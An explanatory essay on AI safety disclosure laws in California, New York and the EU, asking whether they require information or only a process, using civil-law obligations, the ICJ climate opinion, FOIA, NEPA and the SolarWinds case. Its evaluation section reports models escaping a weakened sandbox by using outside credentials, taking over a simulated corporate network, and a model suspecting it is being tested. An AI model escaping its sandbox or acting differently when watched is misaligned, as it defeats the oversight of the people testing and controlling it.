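# Whether AI safety disclosure laws require the information or only a disclosure process

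## What must AI developers disclose about safety, and to whom?

AI safety disclosure laws require companies to report what they have learned about the dangers of the AI models they build. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their protocols for handling catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessment results. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes most of the same duties from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their evaluation results for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models.

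The two American laws cover few companies. They apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model above a set amount of computation, and they put heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies under the California law at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The laws also cover a narrow set of risks. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as roughly the danger that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage. Illinois is following with a similar law that also starts in 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, adds independent audits.

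### Model evaluations and system cards

Most of what a developer knows about such risks comes from model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. One simple evaluation counts how many already published software flaws a model can rediscover. Anthropic ran this test with 1,829 flaws, and its model Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off.

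Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do without being told to. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. The model could solve most of them only by escaping the sandbox. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

An accurate safety disclosure can still mislead if it gives a test result without the test conditions. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network, in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also listed the institute's caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was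 defending the network during the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions made the network easier to take over than a real, defended company's would be. AISI also noted that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results, so the test may understate what the models can do.

The date of a test also matters. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier network, a 32-step simulated attack that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A reader who had only that result in December would have badly misjudged the newest models.

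Developers publish many of their results in system cards, which accompany a model and describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, opens with the model's improvements over its predecessors, then describes how Anthropic releases the same model in two forms, one with extra safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. System cards can be very long. The one for Claude Fable 5 was 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

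A long system card can report a developer's measurements and still not let readers check the judgment based on them, as with Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had participants work on biological and chemical scenarios with the model's help. In the scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, but no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold.

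### Why the developer knows most

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest public case for disclosure. A working group of academics and policy researchers prepared it at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. It starts from the premise that frontier AI companies hold the most complete information about their own models' capabilities and risks. They have this information because they have the models before anyone else, can run them without safeguards, and watch their own staff use them.

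Outsiders see some of this, but usually under conditions the developer sets. AISI, METR (an independent evaluator) and a firm named Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. Researchers without such an arrangement must work with the released product, and Bommasani and colleagues found that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research on it. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for this research.

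The working group's historical cases show what can go wrong when only a company has the evidence about its product's risks. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency themselves. They argue that any company with a product to sell and private knowledge of its risks has a reason to keep quiet about them, whatever its intentions.

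When disclosure was voluntary, developers disclosed unevenly. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. They averaged 47% on risks and 31% on measures to reduce those risks. The scores predate both American laws and the very long system cards of 2026, so they are better evidence of why legislators acted than of what developers disclose now.

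The developer knows more than anyone else, but not everything, and this limits what a disclosure law can achieve. Bommasani and colleagues argue that no developer can fully understand such a new technology alone, and that the value of its disclosures depends on the information it has. For example, a developer cannot disclose the result of a test that nobody has run.

### Why disclosure came before technical standards

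The more obvious way to regulate a dangerous product is to set a safety standard rather than require disclosure. California's building code, for example, sets a maximum step height of 7.5 inches instead of asking builders to describe their approach to stairs. Legislators can set such a limit because builders and regulators spent decades learning, partly by trial and error, which stair designs lead to falls.

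Nobody had comparable experience with AI models when California legislated. Bommasani and colleagues described evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc" and found no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do unaided. They also discussed the "evidence dilemma" described in the International Scientific Report on AI, an expert review that 30 countries helped to oversee. A government that acts early may make useless or unnecessary rules, but if it waits for proof, the harm may happen first. Disclosure can help with this dilemma because it produces evidence that could support more exact rules later. It should also cost companies fairly little, since they already produce much of the information for their own use.

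Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill than SB 53, in September 2024 and then asked for the working group's advice. The group's final report, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill, but SB 53 followed within months. Committee staff at the California State Assembly described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations, much narrower than SB 1047 and with a "very light-touch approach". The legislature also found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so reporting had to become "mandatory, standardized, and objective".

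If there is no settled way to measure a model's dangers, a statute can standardize a report's headings and due date, but hardly its measurements. SB 53 leaves those to each developer, which assesses its models under its own framework. The science of measuring these dangers still has not caught up. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

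Some scholars doubt the whole approach and call it "transparency washing", in which companies publish information that reassures people but nothing changes. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency guarantees neither accountability nor redress, but they argue that publication lets journalists, researchers and governments apply pressure, particularly if someone has a plan for using the information. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the published material is informative. Brookings lists as an open question whether the California reports will contain meaningful information or become boilerplate.

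### Three recipients

A legislature that requires disclosure must also choose who receives the information. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the default should often be the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to spot a technology's harms. California and New York largely follow that advice. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report on its website with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The EU requires much less disclosure to the public. Article 53 of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires the developer to publish a summary of the content it used to train the model, but nothing about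 how the model performed in tests.

Developers can give a regulator, in confidence, information that would be risky or commercially damaging to publish. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets up a similar channel to an office within the Department of Financial Services.

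In the EU, developers keep evaluation results in their technical documentation and share them confidentially with the AI Office when it asks. Some developers have promised more by signing the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments for showing compliance with the AI Act. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must give the AI Office a safety report, called a Model Report, before putting each model on the market. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

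Businesses that build on someone else's model, such as a company making a medical triage tool, need to know where that model fails. The EU Act entitles them to documentation good enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists intended tasks, technical specifications, integration instructions and details of the training data as part of this documentation, but not evaluation results. California and New York provide no separate channel for these businesses, which read the same transparency report as the public. The same test may therefore be summarized on a website for Californians, held in a confidential file for the AI Office, and missing from the documentation that a European business customer receives.

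### The problem of the missing result

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can break into company networks. The model fails with ordinary settings but succeeds when a second team gives it better tools and a larger budget. On release day, the developer publishes a transparency report with something under every heading the statute lists. Every sentence in the report is true, but it describes the first set of runs without mentioning the second.

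Suppose a developer assesses its model and publishes a summary of an assessment on time, but the reader never receives the result that mattered most. Whether the developer has complied depends on the kind of duty the statute creates. An information duty requires the developer to actually give the required information to the person entitled to it, so the developer probably has not complied. A process duty requires only that the developer carry out a required procedure, whatever information results, so it may well have complied. New York's law penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", a phrase consistent with either duty.

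## How does the law separate a duty to give information from a duty to follow a process?

Lawyers in civil-law countries such as France and Belgium have long distinguished an obligation of result, which requires a person to bring about a stated outcome, from an obligation of means, which requires only a proper effort towards one. A carrier who agrees to deliver a crate has an obligation of result, whereas a doctor who agrees to treat a patient has an obligation of means because nobody can promise a cure.

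A law can impose a duty to give information or a duty to follow a process. Obligations of result and obligations of means are levels of strictness, and a law can apply either level to either duty.

### Obligations of result and obligations of means

The French Civil Code of 1804 contained two rules that seemed to conflict. Article 1137 required anyone looking after property to take the care of a "bon père de famille", the old French phrase for a reasonable person, so a careful keeper was not liable if the property was damaged. Under article 1147, anyone who failed to perform an obligation had to pay damages, even if they had been careful, unless an outside cause was to blame.

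The French jurist René Demogue proposed the distinction between obligations of means and obligations of result in a treatise of 1925. Colson (2024), in *Le point sur les obligations de moyens et de résultat*, explains that other scholars used it to end the conflict between articles 1137 and 1147 of the Civil Code by applying the first to obligations of means and the second to obligations of result. Diesse (2004), in *Les applications de l’article 1147 du Code civil de 1804 à 2004*, finds another account of the idea's origin just as convincing, in which Demogue studied court decisions and saw that some contracts called for ordinary diligence, while others called for a definite act.

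Article 5.72 of Belgium's Civil Code, in effect since January 2023, distinguishes obligations of means from obligations of result. An obligation of means sets a care standard. The person must take all the care of a prudent and reasonable person to reach a certain result, and failure is a breach only if they did not take that care. An obligation of result sets a strict standard, under which failure is a breach even if the person took care. The only excuse is force majeure, an outside event that the person could not have prevented.

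The same professional often has a duty to make reasonable efforts toward one result and a duty to achieve another. A lawyer owes a client only reasonable efforts to win the case, but must meet the deadlines. A surgeon does not guarantee that an operation will succeed, but must operate on the correct knee.

The distinction matters most when someone has to prove a breach. A client who blames a lawyer for losing a case must show that the lawyer did less than a reasonable lawyer would have done, but a client whose lawyer missed a deadline only has to show that it was missed, and the lawyer then has to prove an outside cause. This burden of proof also determines who bears the loss when nobody can establish what went wrong.

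A regulator enforcing an AI disclosure law would have serious trouble proving a breach, because the developer holds the test logs and internal messages. Proving that the developer took too little care would require seeing how its staff worked, while proving that a report omitted a required result would require only the report and some evidence that the result existed. A government seeking a penalty usually has to prove the breach under either standard, so the Belgian presumption of fault would not carry over automatically, but the government would have much less to prove under a strict standard.

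A legislature can also choose something in between. Colson lists six grades of obligation that Belgian courts and scholars recognize, although the new code defines only two. The strictest, the guarantee, allows no excuse, not even force majeure. One of the middle grades, the weakened obligation of result, could suit AI disclosure well. The claimant only has to show that the result is missing, and the other side can escape liability by proving that it was not at fault. In a disclosure law, the company would have to prove this, and it is the one that has the records.

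### How courts classify a duty

Courts look first at what the legislature or the parties to a contract said. If that doesn't settle the question, Belgian courts can consider other factors, according to Colson. An uncertain outcome suggests an obligation of means. A professional debtor or a risk of bodily injury makes an obligation of result more likely. Courts may also consider which side is better able to prove what happened.

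Another factor is how much control the person under the duty has over the outcome. Diesse cites a 1955 decision by an Amiens court about a fairground ride operator. The operator had an obligation of result for the safety of customers who sat passively, but only an obligation of means for those who played a particularly active part.

Courts do not always work through these factors in order. In May 2023, Belgium's Court of Cassation upheld a lower court's classification of a duty to use safe medical devices as an obligation of result. The lower court had classified it that way because the outcome was not uncertain, without examining what the parties intended.

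Most of these examples come from contracts, while an AI disclosure law is a statute. But Belgian courts have also used the distinction where no contract exists. They held that a hospital has an obligation of means to let people move around its premises safely, and that the Belgian state has an obligation of result to hold trials within a reasonable time. The trial ruling is closer to a disclosure law because it concerns a public duty to carry out a procedure.

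The UNIDROIT Principles, model rules for international commercial contracts written by an intergovernmental institute, make a similar distinction. Unilex's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)* reproduces them with their official comments. Article 5.1.4 separates a "duty to achieve a specific result" from a "duty of best efforts". The second requires the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances, so a highly specialized firm has to do more than an ordinary one.

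Article 5.1.5 gives four factors for telling the two duties apart:

- **Wording.** A builder who promises that work "will be completed before 31 December" owes a result. A builder who promises "to try" owes best efforts.
- **Price and other terms.** An unusually high price, or a penalty for failure, suggests that the parties agreed on a result.
- **Risk.** A space agency whose past launches failed 22% of the time does not guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit. A supplier who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June does guarantee delivery, since nothing about the task is especially risky.
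- **The other party's influence.** A company that trains a customer's engineers in a new chemical process cannot promise that they will master it, because that depends partly on their competence and attention.

These factors overlap heavily with the Belgian ones but suit bargains between businesses, and they include price but not bodily injury. Articles 5.1.4 and 5.1.5 also lack the Belgian code's explicit rule on proof, although the comments come close to it. If a distributor promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000, the shortfall is itself a failure to perform, unless force majeure applies. If the distributor promised only its best efforts to expand sales, someone has to examine its advertising, its customer visits and the state of the market to judge whether it performed.

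A disclosure law may combine two tasks that differ on the risk factor. Finding everything an AI model can do is more like launching a satellite, because even a competent team may miss an ability. Publishing a result already on file is more like delivering steel. A court with no other guidance could therefore reasonably apply a care standard to the search for dangerous abilities and a strict standard to the reporting of known results. A legislature could override either choice with clear wording.

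### What the law requires, and how strictly

In *Des obligations de diligence, de résultat et de garantie* (1990), the Quebec law professor Paul-André Crépeau argues that, besides knowing that a duty exists and what it covers, one has to determine its "intensity", which can be diligence, result or guarantee. In one of Crépeau's examples, a surveyor who prepares a certificate of a building's location owes a result, so an error is a breach even if the surveyor was careful. In another, an engineer who agrees to make a general visual inspection of a building's structure owes only diligence.

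Lawyers do not all use these terms in the same way. A human-rights ruling in the case-law database of IHRDA, an African human-rights institute, describes an obligation of diligence as one that requires specific actions, and an obligation of result as one that leaves a state free to choose how it reaches the required outcome. If a law ordered a developer to run ten named tests and accepted no excuse for missing one, this would be an obligation of diligence under the ruling's definition, because the law prescribes the actions. It would be an obligation of result under the Belgian code, because taking care is no defense. Anyone who says that a disclosure law imposes "only an obligation of means" therefore needs to say which definition they are using.

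It is clearer to ask separately what the law requires and how strictly. The answers can combine in four ways:

| | Strict standard | Care standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Information duty** | A surveyor must supply a correct location certificate. | Accountants must supply an "honest, thorough and competent" report on a company. |
| **Process duty** | A lawyer must meet the deadlines in a client's case. | An engineer must take reasonable care in a visual inspection. |

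In an illustration in the UNIDROIT comments, a company facing a takeover hires accountants to report on its condition to shareholders. Through incompetence, they produce a report that is much too favorable. They have broken their contract because they did the work badly. If they had worked competently and still reached a wrong figure, the same wording would probably have protected them.

Process duties can be strict. A lawyer who files a day late is in breach even if the document is excellent. The accountants have more room for honest error, even though their duty is to give information. Knowing that a law requires a process is therefore not enough to tell how easily a company can excuse a failure to carry it out.

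### The climate opinion

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) gives a more developed example of a strict process duty. The UN General Assembly asked the court what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions. The court answered in July 2025 with an advisory opinion, which has legal authority but does not bind states as a judgment does.

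Article 4 of the Paris Agreement requires each state to prepare, communicate and maintain successive national climate plans that set out what it intends to achieve. In the opinion, the court described this duty as "procedural in nature and an obligation of result". A state that never submits a plan is therefore in breach, even if its officials worked hard on one.

The court held that a state could not meet the duty by submitting just any plan. Some states had argued that the content was up to them, and the sentence that creates the duty does not specify what a plan must contain. The court relied instead on other parts of the agreement. Under one provision, each plan "will" go further than the last and reflect the state's highest possible ambition. The court read this as a requirement, although the drafters had not used the stronger word "shall". It also reasoned that the provisions requiring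 states to explain their plans clearly and account for them would be "meaningless" if states could write whatever they wanted.

States therefore have only limited discretion over the content of their climate plans. They must exercise due diligence, a standard of care, in making the plans ambitious enough. The court called this standard "stringent" because climate change is such a serious threat, and said each state must do its utmost. How ambitious a plan must be depends on the state's past emissions, level of development and circumstances. Together, the plans must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

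The plan is thus subject to two standards. A state that fails to submit one breaches its duty however hard it tried, but whether the plan is good enough depends on the care and effort behind it. The next sentence of the Paris Agreement requires states to pursue domestic measures that aim to achieve their plans. The court called this duty "substantive" because it concerns action on emissions and not just planning, but held that it was only an obligation of conduct, which is the international lawyer's term for an obligation of means. A state that makes its best efforts and still misses its target has not broken this duty.

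Under the opinion, paperwork alone does not satisfy a strict process duty. The court said that "mere formal preparation" of a plan is not enough. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not comply by publishing a report with a few empty sentences under each heading. However, the court could rely on a lot of text, including an agreed temperature goal and the phrase about highest possible ambition. To interpret an AI statute the same way, a court would need comparable evidence that the legislature cared about the report's quality as well as its existence.

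The court's reasoning also makes the distinction slightly less clear. If a state can breach an obligation of result by submitting a poor plan, a judge has to assess the plan's quality even though the duty is strict. The court accepted that the line between the two kinds of obligation is not always "impermeable". It added that neither kind is automatically more demanding, and that each provision must be interpreted separately.

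### The duty to inquire

Some laws also impose a duty to inquire, which requires a person to produce or look for information that nobody yet knows. This duty can accompany an information duty or form part of a required process. Crépeau's surveyor has to measure the site before certifying anything, and the engineer has to inspect the building.

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty that underlies the Paris Agreement, imposes a duty of this kind. It requires states to develop, update and publish national inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions. The International Court of Justice classified this as an obligation of result that also prescribes certain actions. A state could hardly defend an empty inventory by saying it had never measured its emissions, because the duty to develop one includes finding out what belongs in it.

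The convention also requires states to compile their inventories using comparable methods that they agree on. This makes a strict duty easier to apply, because a state knows what to count and how. AI developers have no such agreed methods for most dangerous abilities.

A duty to inquire can be strict or require only care, and the strict version is not always tougher. Suppose a law requires a developer to run a named cybersecurity test. The developer could run it once, with poor tools, and claim to have complied. If the law instead required reasonable efforts to discover what the model can do, a regulator could examine the developer's elicitation, meaning its efforts to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A strict duty would have the same effect only if the legislature specified the elicitation as well as the test.

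A law that requires developers to publish every worrying result they hold, but imposes no duty to inquire, gives them an incentive to run fewer tests so that they have less to publish. They would probably not stop testing, because they have other reasons to do it, including their own safety and their customers' demands.

### Four test cases

Four imaginary developers help show how much depends on the kind of duty. Each is about to release a model that can break into company networks if given good tools. Each publishes a safety report on time, but none of the reports mentions this ability.

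- **The missing test.** The developer never tested whether the model could break into networks.
- **The weak test.** The developer ran the test with ordinary settings and few attempts. The model failed, and the report says so.
- **The withheld result.** The developer tested the model well and saw it succeed, then left the result out of the report.
- **The lost result.** The developer also tested the model well and saw it succeed. It had a sound system for collecting results, but by mistake this one never reached the people writing the report.

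Suppose a legislature is choosing between four simple laws. A strict information duty would require the developer to publish every material result it holds, meaning any result important enough to affect a reasonable reader's judgment. Its care version would require reasonable efforts to publish them. A strict process duty would require the developer to collect results from all its teams and have a senior employee review them before release. Its care version would require reasonable care in running that procedure. None of the four laws requires testing, so the last column of the table adds a separate duty to inquire.

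| Case | Strict information duty | Information duty with a care standard | Strict process duty | Process duty with a care standard | Separate duty to inquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing test** | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach if the law names the test, or if a careful developer would have run it |
| **Weak test** | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach if the law requires reasonable elicitation |
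| **Withheld result** | Breach | Breach | Probably no breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
| **Lost result** | Breach | No breach | Breach only if someone missed a required step | No breach | No breach |

A developer that never ran the test has no result to publish, collect or review, so even the strict information duty does not help. Whether the developer has breached a duty to inquire depends on the law's wording. If the law names the test, failing to run it is a breach. If the law requires reasonable efforts to find dangerous abilities, the regulator has to show that a careful developer would have run this test. That should be easy for network attacks, since the UK AI Security Institute and others already test for them, but much harder for an ability that nobody had thought of.

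The developer with the weak test has also published everything it holds. It might still breach the strict information duty if its report did not describe the settings and the number of attempts. But if the report describes them accurately, the developer can only have breached a duty to inquire, and it might have met even that duty if the law only required it to run the test. A regulator could cite the climate opinion's point about mere formality and argue that a token test does not count as a test. Its argument would be stronger under a law that required reasonable elicitation.

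Withholding a result breaches both information duties, since a developer that knowingly leaves out an important finding has not made reasonable efforts to publish it. It may not breach the process duties, because the developer collected the result and a senior employee reviewed it, which is all the imaginary law required. A court might decide that a review that ends in concealment is not a genuine review, but it would be adding a requirement that the text doesn't state. The legislature could avoid the problem by making publication of material results one of the required steps, which would put an information duty inside the process duty.

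The choice between a strict standard and a care standard matters most for the lost result. Under the strict information duty, the developer is in breach because the result did not reach the reader, and its own clerical error is not force majeure. This is harsh on a company that tested its model well and built a good system, though it gives the company a reason to double-check its reports. Under the care standard, one mistake in a sound system is not a breach. Under the strict process duty, the developer is in breach if someone skipped a step, but not if staff carried out every step and lost the file anyway.

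Outsiders would have trouble telling some of these cases apart, because the published report mentions no successful attack in any of them. A developer that withheld a result could claim to have lost it. Under a care standard, the regulator would have to disprove that claim with the developer's own records. Under the weakened obligation of result that Belgian courts recognize, the developer would have to prove that its system was sound and that the loss was a mistake.

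## What have courts required when the duty is to follow a process?

A developer that left a dangerous result out of its safety report might argue that the omission happened even though it followed a sound procedure. Courts have long dealt with this kind of defense. The FBI, the US Forest Service and the software company SolarWinds all defeated claims about missing information or analysis because the laws at issue governed their procedures. A Welsh police force lost because it had never tried to find the information that mattered.

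### Searching for records

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, doubted that Congress had wanted to burden agencies with finding every nonexempt document regardless of expense, though it acknowledged that the Act could be read to impose that strict duty. Judges therefore examine how the agency searched, and a document that the search missed does not prove a breach.

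The best-known statement of this rule comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Weisberg v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1983). Harold Weisberg, who wrote books on the assassination of President Kennedy, had sued for the FBI's scientific tests on the evidence. By this decision, his fourth appeal, the dispute had narrowed to two main items. The first was a photographic plate from a test of a lead smear, possibly left by a bullet, on a curbstone near the shooting. The FBI admitted that the plate had once existed, and a former agent thought that someone must have discarded it. The second, which may never have existed, was a report on whether two holes in Kennedy's shirt lined up when the collar was buttoned.

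The FBI won without producing either. An agency has to show that its search was "reasonably calculated to uncover all relevant documents", and the testimony of Special Agent John Kilty, who had searched at least three times, satisfied the court. For the last search, he spent parts of ten days looking and asked the heads of the laboratory's units where anything connected with the case might be. He also went through old test data from unrelated cases in case the plate was there.

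In 1980, with the same plate missing, the government had failed to persuade the same court. It had relied on two short affidavits from Kilty that did not say which files were searched, who searched them, or how, so Weisberg could not challenge the search. The court sent the case back because the FBI had not yet proved that it had complied, but did not find that it had broken the law. The main difference in 1983 was the evidence about the search.

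An agency can therefore fail by searching badly or by being unable to show that it searched well. In *Steinberg v. United States Department of Justice* (1994), the D.C. Circuit accepted the FBI's search but had "considerable doubt" about one by a federal prosecutor's office in Boston, so it sent that part of the case back. A missing document can also be evidence of a bad search, since the 1983 opinion allowed that an agency's failure to find something may sometimes be impossible to believe. It cited an earlier case in which the National Security Agency, whose job is to gather and pass on information, seemed to have no way to find files that the requester had described in detail.

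FOIA puts the burden of proof on the agency, much as Belgium's weakened obligation of result puts it on the person who owes the duty.

The reasonable-search rule covers only finding records. Once an agency has found a record, it has an information duty. The D.C. Circuit said in *Weisberg v. United States Department of Justice* (1980) that the agency must prove that each requested document has been produced, is unidentifiable or is wholly exempt. Both duties arose in another of Weisberg's lawsuits, about the assassination of Martin Luther King. In *Weisberg v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1984), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had searched adequately, since it had released about 60,000 pages and Weisberg could only speculate that there were more. But the trial judge had separately made the Department of Justice justify its deletions in a sample of one document in every two hundred,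 and ordered a second sample when too many pages in the first had no deletions.

An agency can thus lose a record without breaking the law, but it needs a legal ground to withhold one it finds. A similar law for AI developers would be much more lenient about losing a result than about withholding one.

Weisberg asked the court to order new tests if the old results did not turn up. One would establish whether someone had patched the curbstone, and the other whether the holes in the shirt coincided. The court refused because FOIA requires agencies to search for and release documents they already have, but not to create new ones or investigate matters outside their records.

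### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 goes further by requiring federal agencies to produce analysis that does not yet exist. Before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment, an agency must prepare an environmental impact statement that covers, among other things, the expected harm and the alternatives.

In 1978 a company applied for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an unspoiled mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service studied the proposal in almost 150 pages and 12 appendices. It compared five levels of development and looked at 75 animal species, of which it expected 31 to decline. It also listed ways to reduce the damage to air quality and the local mule deer, but it called them conceptual, and many depended on the county or the state. An appeals court ruled the study inadequate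 because it lacked a complete plan for reducing the harm. The court also required an analysis of the worst case if the agency could not get good enough information about the deer.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) prescribes a process and leaves the decision to the agency. The Forest Service could therefore have approved a ski resort even at the cost of the entire deer herd, as long as it had first identified and evaluated the loss. The Act forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Critics say the ruling reduced NEPA to a ritual.

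That reading of the opinion is too harsh, however agencies have since applied it. The Supreme Court said that an impact statement must still contain a reasonably complete discussion of how to reduce the harm, because readers cannot otherwise judge how serious the harm is. Harm is less serious if a small expense would fix it than if a very large one would only slightly reduce it. The Forest Service would have breached its duty if it had left out the discussion of mitigation.

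An agency also could not skip a harm because it lacked information about it. The government had replaced its worst-case rule in 1986, and the justices accepted the new rule. When information about a reasonably foreseeable and significant harm was unavailable, the agency had to summarize the existing credible scientific evidence, then evaluate the harm using methods that scientists generally accept. The duty covered unlikely harms if the damage could be severe.

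NEPA, which some people cite as the model of a law that "only requires a process," leaves the environmental outcome to the agency but comes close to requiring that the public be informed. In *Robertson*, the justices described the impact statement as a guarantee that relevant information would reach a wider audience, even though the agency could then approve a project that ruined the deer herd. Applied to an AI disclosure law, *Robertson* would support a developer's freedom to release a dangerous model after reporting the danger. It offers much less support for leaving the danger out of the report.

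In 2025 the Supreme Court sided with agencies on how far a NEPA analysis must reach and who decides. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal regulator, had approved a new 88-mile railway in Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin. Environmental groups and a Colorado county objected, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that the Board should have considered the effects of more oil drilling at one end and more refining at the other. According to ELR's summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the justices reversed 8–0. They held that the drilling and refining were separate from the railway in time and place, and that the lower court had not given the Board the substantial deference NEPA requires.

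According to Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*, a law firm's account, this deference should extend to the scope of a review, the alternatives it considers and its level of detail, so long as the agency stays within a "broad zone of reasonableness". An agency that ignored serious damage from the railway itself would presumably fall outside that zone. Even then, the remedy might be weak, because a court that finds a review deficient need not always cancel the approval while the agency does more work, according to *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* by Perkins Coie, also a law firm.

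After *Seven County*, courts defer, within wide limits, to an agency's decision about how much analysis to do. A private AI developer could not claim this for its own safety report, because the deference rests on a general law about how courts review government agencies. A regulator that had accepted the report might be able to claim it if someone sued the regulator for being too lenient.

### Disclosure controls at SolarWinds

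The closest parallel to a developer's internal reporting system comes from securities law. Rule 13a-15 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to maintain "disclosure controls and procedures", the internal systems that carry important information to the executives who decide what to tell investors. A company can break this rule even if everything it publishes is true, and it can publish something incomplete without breaking the rule.

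SolarWinds sold software to government agencies and many of the largest American companies. In 2020 hackers, probably from Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in an update to its Orion product, which gave them potential access to thousands of customers. In December the company realized what had happened. Two customers had reported suspicious activity involving the software in June and October, but the reports had not reached senior management. The SEC argued that staff had misclassified both incidents and that the company's disclosure controls were therefore deficient.

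In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, dismissed that claim. *SDNY Court Dismisses Several SEC Claims Against SolarWinds and its CISO* (Odell, Kolodner and colleagues, 2024) explains his reasoning. SolarWinds had a system for classifying incidents and escalating the serious ones, and the SEC had not identified a flaw in its design. The company's rules called for telling management about an incident that affected multiple customers, but the SEC had not alleged that anyone had definitively linked the two reports. Even if staff had misclassified both, two mistakes would not have been enough to support the claim, since "errors happen without systemic deficiencies". The judge took the same view of a 2018 warning about the company's remote-access network that never reached the chief executive.

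The rule required a system, so the judge asked whether the system was deficient, and the importance of the lost information mattered little. The two reports were early traces of an attack on the company's main product, and investors would have wanted to know what they meant. Under this reading, a developer with a sound reporting system would be in the same position whether the system missed a trivial result or one about a catastrophic ability.

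SolarWinds did not rule out disclosure-controls claims. As Odell and colleagues point out, the judge rejected the SEC's disclosure-controls claim on the facts it alleged. He rejected another claim, about "internal accounting controls", as a matter of law, because those controls concern financial transactions, not passwords. The SEC might have done better with evidence about the system and not just its failures on two occasions, such as evidence that the classification scheme could never have flagged a customer's report or that staff had misclassified incidents for years.

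The SolarWinds case differs from Weisberg's mostly in who had to prove what. The FBI had to describe its search in detail before it could win, while SolarWinds could get the claim dismissed because the SEC had not identified a defect in the company's own system.

The surviving claims concerned a statement on the company's website that described strong passwords and tightly limited access to sensitive data. The SEC alleged that employees used passwords like "solarwinds123" and had far more access than they needed. These claims fell under the law on misleading statements, which does not depend on a company's internal procedures. They also failed, and *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) reports that the SEC later acknowledged in a joint filing that SolarWinds had implemented practices described in the statement, including enforcing complex passwords. The two sides announced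 a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it.

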